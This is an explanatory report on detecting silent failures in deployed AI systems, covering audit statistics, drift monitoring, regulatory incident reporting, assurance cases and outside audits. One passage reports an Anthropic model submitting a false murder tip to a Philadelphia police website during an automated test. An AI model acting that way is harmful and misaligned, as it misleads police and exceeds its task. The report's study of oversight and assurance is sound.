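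In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under the guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and estimate how much worse the system could perform on new data. The system should also monitor its inputs and alert users when an input falls outside those conditions. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal rules for trustworthy AI.

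This guidance comes closer than the AI Act to requiring warnings. Older aircraft rules already link the permitted probability of a failure to its severity, so the one-in-a-billion target applies only to catastrophic failures. Engineers also assess an instrument that goes blank separately from one that shows a wrong value without warning, and they usually treat the wrong value as more dangerous. A declared accuracy figure does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

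Like other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, an input monitor would miss a mistake made in ordinary weather. Because testing cannot demonstrate that a system meets the strictest targets, it makes sense to begin with systems that assist a pilot and whose failure would not by itself cause a crash.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and nobody is required to check whether organisations follow it. NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document where this may not hold, and show that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Organisations decide how much risk to accept.

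The framework does recommend that organisations document the risks they cannot or will not measure, which would be valuable in any of the binding rules. For the scan program, the supplier would have to write that it does not know how many of the cleared patients had tumours. A hospital can make this binding in the purchase contract, and it can refuse to let the program send patients home until the supplier can provide that number.

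## How are hidden failures found once a system is in use?

The supplier of the scan program can find out how many cleared patients had tumours only if somebody checks those patients. Incident reports won't provide the number, because a person has to notice a failure before reporting it, and users often give no sign when they encounter one.

Some failures are visible only across many cases. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it reports 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, even though a doctor who saw just one of those patients would have had nothing to report.

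### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

A random audit checks cases whether or not anyone suspects an error. Suppose radiologists read 300 randomly chosen scans that an AI program has cleared and find no missed tumour. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or about 1%. If the program clears 10,000 scans a month, it could still be missing up to 100 tumours in that time.

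The chance that the audit finds at least one miss is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, where *p* is the true miss rate:

| True miss rate | Misses expected in 300 scans | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.12 | 11% |

An audit of this size can reveal a high miss rate, but it can't confirm a very low one. At 300 scans a month, the hospital would need 25 months without a miss to support its limit of one miss in 2,500 scans, and the program and the mix of patients would have to stay the same throughout. If the radiologists found two misses in the first 300 scans, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 2.4%.

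The hospital also has to decide which scans to draw. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of the cleared scans come from an old scanner. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them, and finding no misses among those 30 would give an upper bound on the miss rate of about 10%. If the hospital instead drew 150 scans from the old scanner and 150 from the others, finding no misses would give a bound of about 2% for each group. The hospital would have to weight the two results by group size to estimate the overall rate.

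### Waiting for the right answer

Radiologists who audit scans can miss tumours too, so the hospital also needs later evidence, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis at another clinic. It has to collect this evidence for the patients the program cleared as well as those it flagged.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients scanned have tumours. The program labels 80 of their scans "suspicious" and clears the other 20. Doctors biopsy only patients with suspicious scans, so a hospital that counts tumours from biopsies will conclude that the program found them all. If the hospital checks a cancer registry two years later and finds 12 diagnoses among the cleared patients, the apparent detection rate falls to 87% (80 out of 92). After five years it has found 18, and the rate is 82% (80 out of 98), close to the true figure of 80%. Some tumours diagnosed that late may not have existed at the time of the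 scan, so a radiologist has to re-examine the original scans before the hospital counts them as misses.

By the time the right answer is known, the supplier may have replaced the program several times. In public services, the agency may never learn the right answer. If someone is wrongly refused a benefit and doesn't appeal, their file looks like a correct refusal. Appeals are also a poor sample of an agency's mistakes, because some people are more able to appeal than others. To find out how often it wrongly refuses people, the agency would have to fully investigate a random sample of refusals.

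### Running a new version silently

Before switching to a new version, a hospital can run it alongside the old one. Both versions process every scan, but staff see only the old version's labels, so a bad update can't harm anyone during the trial.

When there are only two possible labels, the hospital can compare the two versions' error counts by checking only the scans on which they disagree, because they are either both right or both wrong on the rest. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 10,000 scans, and follow-up shows that the new version was right on 100 of those and the old version on 50. The new version made exactly 50 fewer errors across all 10,000 scans, and the hospital had to check only 1.5% of them to find this out.

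A silent trial that looks for disagreements between the old and new versions of a system can't show how many errors remain. If both versions missed the same 100 tumours, those patients would not appear among the disagreements. The trial also can't show how staff would respond to the new version's labels.

### Watching the inputs for drift

Because engineers learn the correct answers late, they also monitor the data that a system receives. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the usual procedure, in which software compares recent inputs with a reference set, often the training data, and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold. Engineers may then investigate, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

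One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's current share, *a*ᵢ, with its share in the reference data, *r*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

If patients over 70 made up 30% of the training data but are now 50% of the hospital's patients, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.17. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1. A PSI this high shows that the mix of patients has changed, but the program may work just as well as before if it reads the scans of older and younger patients equally well.

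A rise in errors that triggers no alarm is more dangerous. Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answers changes. Suppose a government lowers the income limit for a benefit from £20,000 to £18,000, but nobody updates the program that decides claims. If 5% of claimants earn between those amounts and otherwise qualify, the program now wrongly approves all of them. The claims look the same as before, so the PSI stays at zero. Monitoring the outputs would not reveal the errors either, because the program still approves the same share of claims.

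Drift monitoring is cheap and fast, so it is a sensible way to decide when to run an extra audit, but it doesn't justify cancelling a planned audit when it detects no drift.

### When users' knowledge goes out of date

Suppliers often respond to drift by retraining the model, which can leave users with an outdated idea of how it behaves. A radiologist who has learned over two years that the program is dependable on small tumours may not know that an update has made it less so. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity", which occurs when even experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Copies of a product can also come to behave differently if each hospital retrains its copy on its own patients, so a doctor who changes jobs may find that the same product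 gives different answers at the new hospital.

Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates to an AI system sharply reduced the joint accuracy of the system and its users. Their joint accuracy recovered once the users had relearned when to rely on the system. An update can therefore make a hospital's decisions worse for a while even if it improves the program.

Ordinary explanation tools don't solve this because they describe only the current version. Hatherley considers tools that would compare versions and explain, for example, why the program cleared a patient last month but flags a similar one today. These explanations would only approximate what changed inside the model, and plausible ones could make users overconfident. Developers could also issue an "update card" with each release, listing changes in performance, training data and known limitations. Issuing cards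 becomes impractical if the model changes every other day, and a card about general performance may not help a doctor with a particular patient.

Another remedy is to limit how much an update changes. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version made 200 errors in the silent trial above and got the other 9,800 scans right. The new version gets 9,750 of those right, so the score is 99.5%. A developer who insisted on 100% would have to reject this update even though it makes 50 fewer errors overall. The score also doesn't show whether the 50 new errors are in the kinds of cases that users had stopped checking.

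Under the AI Act, a change requires a new assessment if it alters the system's purpose, or if the provider had not planned for it and it affects compliance. Many smaller changes need no assessment but could still affect how far a doctor should rely on the system. To avoid sending users too many notices, Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance for telling each group of users about such changes. A hospital might ask for a notice whenever the miss rate on any type of scanner rises by a fifth, even if the overall rate stays within its limit. They accept that no single method can determine the right thresholds. The proposal also covers only what somebody measures, so an unmeasured rise in misses would not lead to a notice.

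### What the AI Act requires after a sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on their systems' performance for as long as the systems are in use. Providers must write a monitoring plan, but the article neither requires audits of unflagged cases nor specifies how many to check. The European Commission was going to write a compulsory template for these plans, but according to Mondaq (2026), providers no longer have to follow one since the 2026 amendment. This saves paperwork, but a compulsory template could have made every provider state how many unflagged outputs it checks, if any.

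Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but less time for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems start.

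A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not limit how long the incident can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a 15-day deadline starting at discovery would not have shortened the delay.

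### Reports and recalls of medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a group of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people used each device, so the counts don't show that these two products were the worst.

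The reports also lacked detail. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked a date, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but neither linked it to the device. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, both about its failure to send emergency alerts. Its low number of reports would have made it look like one of the safest products in the database.

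Another report shows how a wrong result can be discovered by chance. A patient had a negative result from a heart scan analysis, later developed serious chest pain, and had another scan that showed the first result was wrong. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. If the patient had felt well, probably nobody would have reported anything.

Recalls are rarer than reports. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, and that 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. These figures would not include problems that take years to become visible, especially for recent devices.

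Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possible reason is that their devices have more users, and so more people who might notice a fault. Devices without reported clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

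Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found weaker evidence for a link with missing clinical studies. Their estimate was an increase of 39% in the rate of recall, but the data were also compatible with a decrease. They counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. They also searched for problem reports in the FDA's database and for safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries:

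| Where they found reports or notices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA database and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Reports are informative when they exist, since devices with reports were much more likely to be recalled. But Ren and colleagues found no public report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, or about half. They matched reports to devices by name, so they may have missed some.

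Companies could find more faults by monitoring their AI tools in use, but few seem to have promised the FDA that they would. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Crashes are easier to notice than missed tumours, so a reporting system should work better for vehicles than for cancer detection. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers systems that do all the driving and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

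NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Operators of fully automated vehicles also have five days to report a crash in which a vehicle is towed away, and must report many less serious crashes monthly. They no longer have to report some minor crashes, such as when another car hits a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

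Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 car solely because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change and argues that the regulator should have strengthened the programme instead. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to declare. This saves some needless paperwork, but a month without a report could now mean either that a company had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report them.

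Companies can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts the company. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will report more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if its cars are no more dangerous. By late 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. But Tesla also had more Level 2 cars on the road and collected more data from them, and without mileage data the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to safety.

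Reports can also arrive late or with parts missing. In October 2025 NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating numerous reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes they described (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it says it has fixed, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes as confidential until 2026, when it released all 17. Electrek concluded from them that the automated system had not been at fault in most cases, so the evidence Tesla had withheld from the public was largely in its own favour.

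The most serious known omission from a crash report involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. The company maintained that it had shown regulators the full video, but a law firm it hired to investigate found that staff often played the video without pointing out what happened after the impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

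Cruise reported the crash, as required, without disclosing the software's worst mistake. A regulator that received only the written reports would have had no reason to examine what made the car pull over. Regulators therefore need access to the original video and logs as much as they need a reporting deadline.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Several people who responded to NHTSA's 2026 consultation wanted the agency to change what companies must report. NHTSA refused to add near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. It intends to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation, which will give the public another chance to comment.

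Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades, partly because of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

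The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, so pilots have less to fear from reporting honestly. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which have their own mandatory procedures.

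In confidential reports, people can explain why something went wrong and disclose mistakes that nobody else would have discovered. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, and people can only report problems they notice. Many airlines therefore also search recorded data from routine flights for events such as unusually steep descents, whether or not the crew reported them.

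A similar scheme could help with the scan program. A radiologist who found an old tumour on a cleared scan could report it to an independent body without exposing a colleague to blame, and that body could warn every hospital using the same program. The comparison fits developers less well, because the aviation scheme protects individuals who might lose their licence, whereas a developer has sales to protect and often holds the only complete records. A promise of confidentiality might not have made Cruise more forthcoming, and it could have kept the dragging from the public.

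Mandatory reporting therefore works better for injuries and for companies, while confidential reporting works better for near misses and for the staff who see them. When failures are silent, however, mandatory reporting gives an advantage to companies that never audit their systems, because they have less to report. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring each company to state how many unflagged outputs it checked as well as how many failures it found. A supplier that reported three missed tumours in 7,500 audited scans would then look better than one that reported none without auditing any scans.

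## Can an assurance case or an outside audit justify confidence?

A hospital that learns auditors found three missed tumours in 7,500 scans still has to decide whether the program is safe to use. The answer depends partly on whether the audited scans resemble the hospital's own and whether the auditors would have recognised a miss. An assurance case sets out how the evidence is supposed to support the decision. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety, as is usual for nuclear plants and railways.

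### A case for a triage tool

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes stop the train within 500 metres". Evidence includes test results and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. A defeater is a stated reason why some step might fail. The people who write the case must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

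Suppose a hospital wants a tool that marks chest X-rays "urgent" or "routine". Radiologists read urgent X-rays within an hour and routine ones within three days. Every X-ray gets read, but a patient with a collapsed lung could die while waiting. The hospital's main claim is that fewer than one in 1,000 X-rays marked routine show an urgent condition, and that it would find out if the rate rose above this limit. It divides the claim into four:

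| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tool met the limit in testing | No urgent conditions in 4,000 test X-rays marked routine | The one radiologist who supplied the right answers may have overlooked some conditions |
| The test X-rays resemble the hospital's own | Similar ages and scanners | Intensive care uses a portable scanner that the developer never tested |
| Unreadable files go straight to a radiologist | The tool passed on all 50 damaged files in a trial | Nobody tried a file that loaded only in part |
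| The hospital would notice if the tool exceeded the limit | No recorded misses in 20,000 routine X-rays | Staff may never record a missed case as an error |

The last defeater is the most serious. A radiologist who opens a routine X-ray after two days and sees a collapsed lung will phone the ward and report the finding, but nobody has to record that the tool was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to ask how much each piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. The hospital's empty error log is weak evidence by this test. Suppose staff record 1% of misses. If a good tool missed ten urgent cases in 20,000 X-rays, half the limit, the log would be empty 90% of the time. If a bad tool missed 60, it would be empty 55% of the time. The empty log is therefore only 1.7 times as likely with the good tool as with the bad one.

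To answer the defeater, the hospital needs evidence that does not depend on anyone reporting a miss, such as a random audit with planted urgent cases. If a radiologist rereads 3,400 routine X-rays, catches 90% of the planted cases and finds no other urgent cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is just under one in 1,000. This result would be about 2,000 times as likely with the good tool as with the bad one. But the hospital should plan a larger sample, because finding a single miss would put the bound above the limit, and even the good tool would fail an audit of this size nearly four times in five.

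It would also have to check for deaths and emergency admissions among patients marked routine, since some conditions do not show on an X-ray. The fourth sub-claim is about the future, so one audit cannot support it. The hospital has to commit to repeating the audit, particularly after updates.

### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

A developer can collect evidence for a case while building the tool. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for doing so, which they developed at the University of York. It combines reusable patterns of argument with a process in six stages:

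1. Define the model's role in the larger system and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can test, such as a maximum miss rate for each urgent condition.
3. Collect data and justify the choice.
4. Train the model and justify how.
5. Test the model on data kept apart from training.
6. Install the model in the full system and check that it still meets the requirements.

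*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies all six stages of the process to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

AMLAS is designed for models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use, so it suits the triage tool better than it suits a language-model agent. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) states that AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. A developer could meet these requirements without measuring how many errors the tool flags, but could add that measure at the second stage.

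The hospital could build its own case on the developer's. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases like this, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' cases. This saves work, but the hospital needs to see the developer's defeaters as well as its claims, or it might never learn that nobody tested a portable scanner.

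Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, respond to complaints that assurance is slow and expensive by proposing to make it more rigorous, which they think would help innovation. They want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The triage case fails this requirement. Even if the tool met the limit in testing, and the hospital's scanners and patients' ages were similar to those in the test, the tool could do worse at the hospital because its patients are more seriously ill. To make the step deductive, the hospital would have to add a claim that no other difference between its patients and those in the test raises the miss rate. That claim is hard to support, but stating it lets critics challenge it.

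Bloomfield and Rushby also want a finished argument to be "indefeasible", which means that its assessors can't think of any new information that would change their judgement. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the assessors' imagination. In Wu's record of failures in a personal assistant, most of the problems that the daily audit missed were of a type nobody had thought of. Outsiders can help. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides generic defeaters for others to reuse and describes two "defeater workshops", attended by British defence officials and by outside experts from the United States and Germany.

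### Where to draw the boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply these ideas to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to make the system meet its safety requirements. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers decided what the requirements should be. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

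They worry most that AI developers define the system too narrowly, including the algorithm but not the people and services around it. By contrast, the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. If the triage tool marked 40% of X-rays urgent, it might miss almost nothing, but radiologists could no longer read the urgent ones within an hour. An assurance case about the tool alone would succeed even though patients with collapsed lungs waited longer than before.

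The developer of a general language model can't do this analysis for every hospital that might use it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest that developers work through representative uses in detail, including ordinary ones. They criticise an international scientific report on AI safety for setting aside narrow systems, because companies now use general models for narrow purposes. They also point out that a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people face it.

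Bloomfield and Rushby consider current tests of AI too weak for critical uses. Testers try random inputs or look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, but no established theory connects the results to how the model will behave in use. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround the model with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly. They also want decision-makers to consider how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detected it. By this standard, a system that fails silently needs a stronger case than one whose failures are obvious, even if both fail equally often.

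### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, recounts the accident in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013).

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In an extract from his review, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. His explanation, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, is that the people involved widely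 assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

This is the same mistake as trusting the scan program because of its three quiet years. People should have used the case to question the aircraft's record, but they relied on the record and did not look hard for dangers.

Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the result as a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the review's criticisms of military safety cases in general: they were written to reach the desired answer, the people who operated the equipment had too little input, and auditors tended to check how a case had been produced rather than whether it was right. At the hospital with the triage tool, such an auditor might confirm that an error log existed without asking a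 radiologist whether anyone used it.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, they should also be "home-grown" and easy to understand. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up a new military aviation regulator, the MAA, but rejected the new name (UK MAA, 2014).

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

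Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who tested independently written programs with John Knight, objects more generally to asking people to argue that a system is safe. She argues that this encourages confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence of safety. She would have them look for ways the system could cause harm. In 2011 she also complained that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, with no data on whether the cases worked.

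Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one. The review described it as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which implies that a competent case could have saved the aircraft. But regulators have to judge safety cases by what companies actually produce, often under commercial pressure.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that complacency and confirmation bias are the primary hazards in assurance, and their defeaters are meant to counter both. Assessors can also start from the claim that a system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what Leveson wants. But a team that writes its own defeaters can choose ones that are easy to answer.

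The lack of data is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby point to aviation's long experience, but civil aviation has mostly certified software against detailed standards, so its record is weak evidence about safety cases in particular. Serious accidents are also rare, and industries that adopt safety cases often change other practices at the same time, which makes the effect of safety cases hard to measure. A hospital should therefore give a supplier no credit just for having a case. The benefit is that someone who doubts the conclusion can find the step they disagree with, if they are allowed to read the case.

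### Who does the checking?

Outsiders may think of defeaters that a supplier's own staff missed or preferred not to mention. What they find depends on what they can see, who pays them and what a mistake would cost them:

| | Access | Incentives | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Potentially everything | The supplier wants to sell the product | The supplier may have to pay for harm that victims can prove |
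| Paid certifier | Mostly what the supplier shows | The certifier wants the supplier to return | Varies by country and contract |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Better if the supplier neither chooses nor pays the auditor | Depends on professional rules and the contract |

Liability is a weak check on suppliers and certifiers when failures go unnoticed, because a patient who never learns that a triage tool delayed treatment will not sue either of them.

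A scandal over breast implants shows how a paid certifier can fail. The French company PIP filled implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved its quality system. PIP knew about the inspections in advance and hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the rules of the time, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires certifiers to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers.

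An auditor's independence is a matter of degree, since companies also pay their financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would protect auditors who act in good faith from some legal claims, but only if they follow established practice. That condition matters because an auditor who can never be liable has less reason to be careful.

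### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system from outside, plus a little internal information | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
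| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that large investments would be made soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Audits at the first two levels can reveal honest mistakes but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception. At every level, a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major update.

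Silent failures often involve no deception, so even a low-level audit could find some. But the levels mainly describe how deeply auditors can investigate, and even a deep investigation can examine the wrong things. An AAL-2 auditor receives records of past incidents, which leave out the ones nobody noticed, and repeats some of the company's tests, which may miss the same failures again. A hospital reading the report would still need to know whether the auditors had checked any unflagged outputs.

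The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though their experience also makes them well placed to know what access such work needs.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto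 the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI also describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments and monitors, which partly provide the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby found missing from developers' plans in 2024.

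In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The doubt is reasonable because a safety case also needs an argument that the precautions are enough when taken together.

The guidelines also ask for dissent, including "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. This is a good way to find defeaters if staff feel free to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising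 concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). If the researchers are right that their former colleagues are afraid to speak, OpenAI's safety cases will contain fewer awkward defeaters, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Outside assessors could raise some of the missing doubts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks and will see safety case documents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it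 only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

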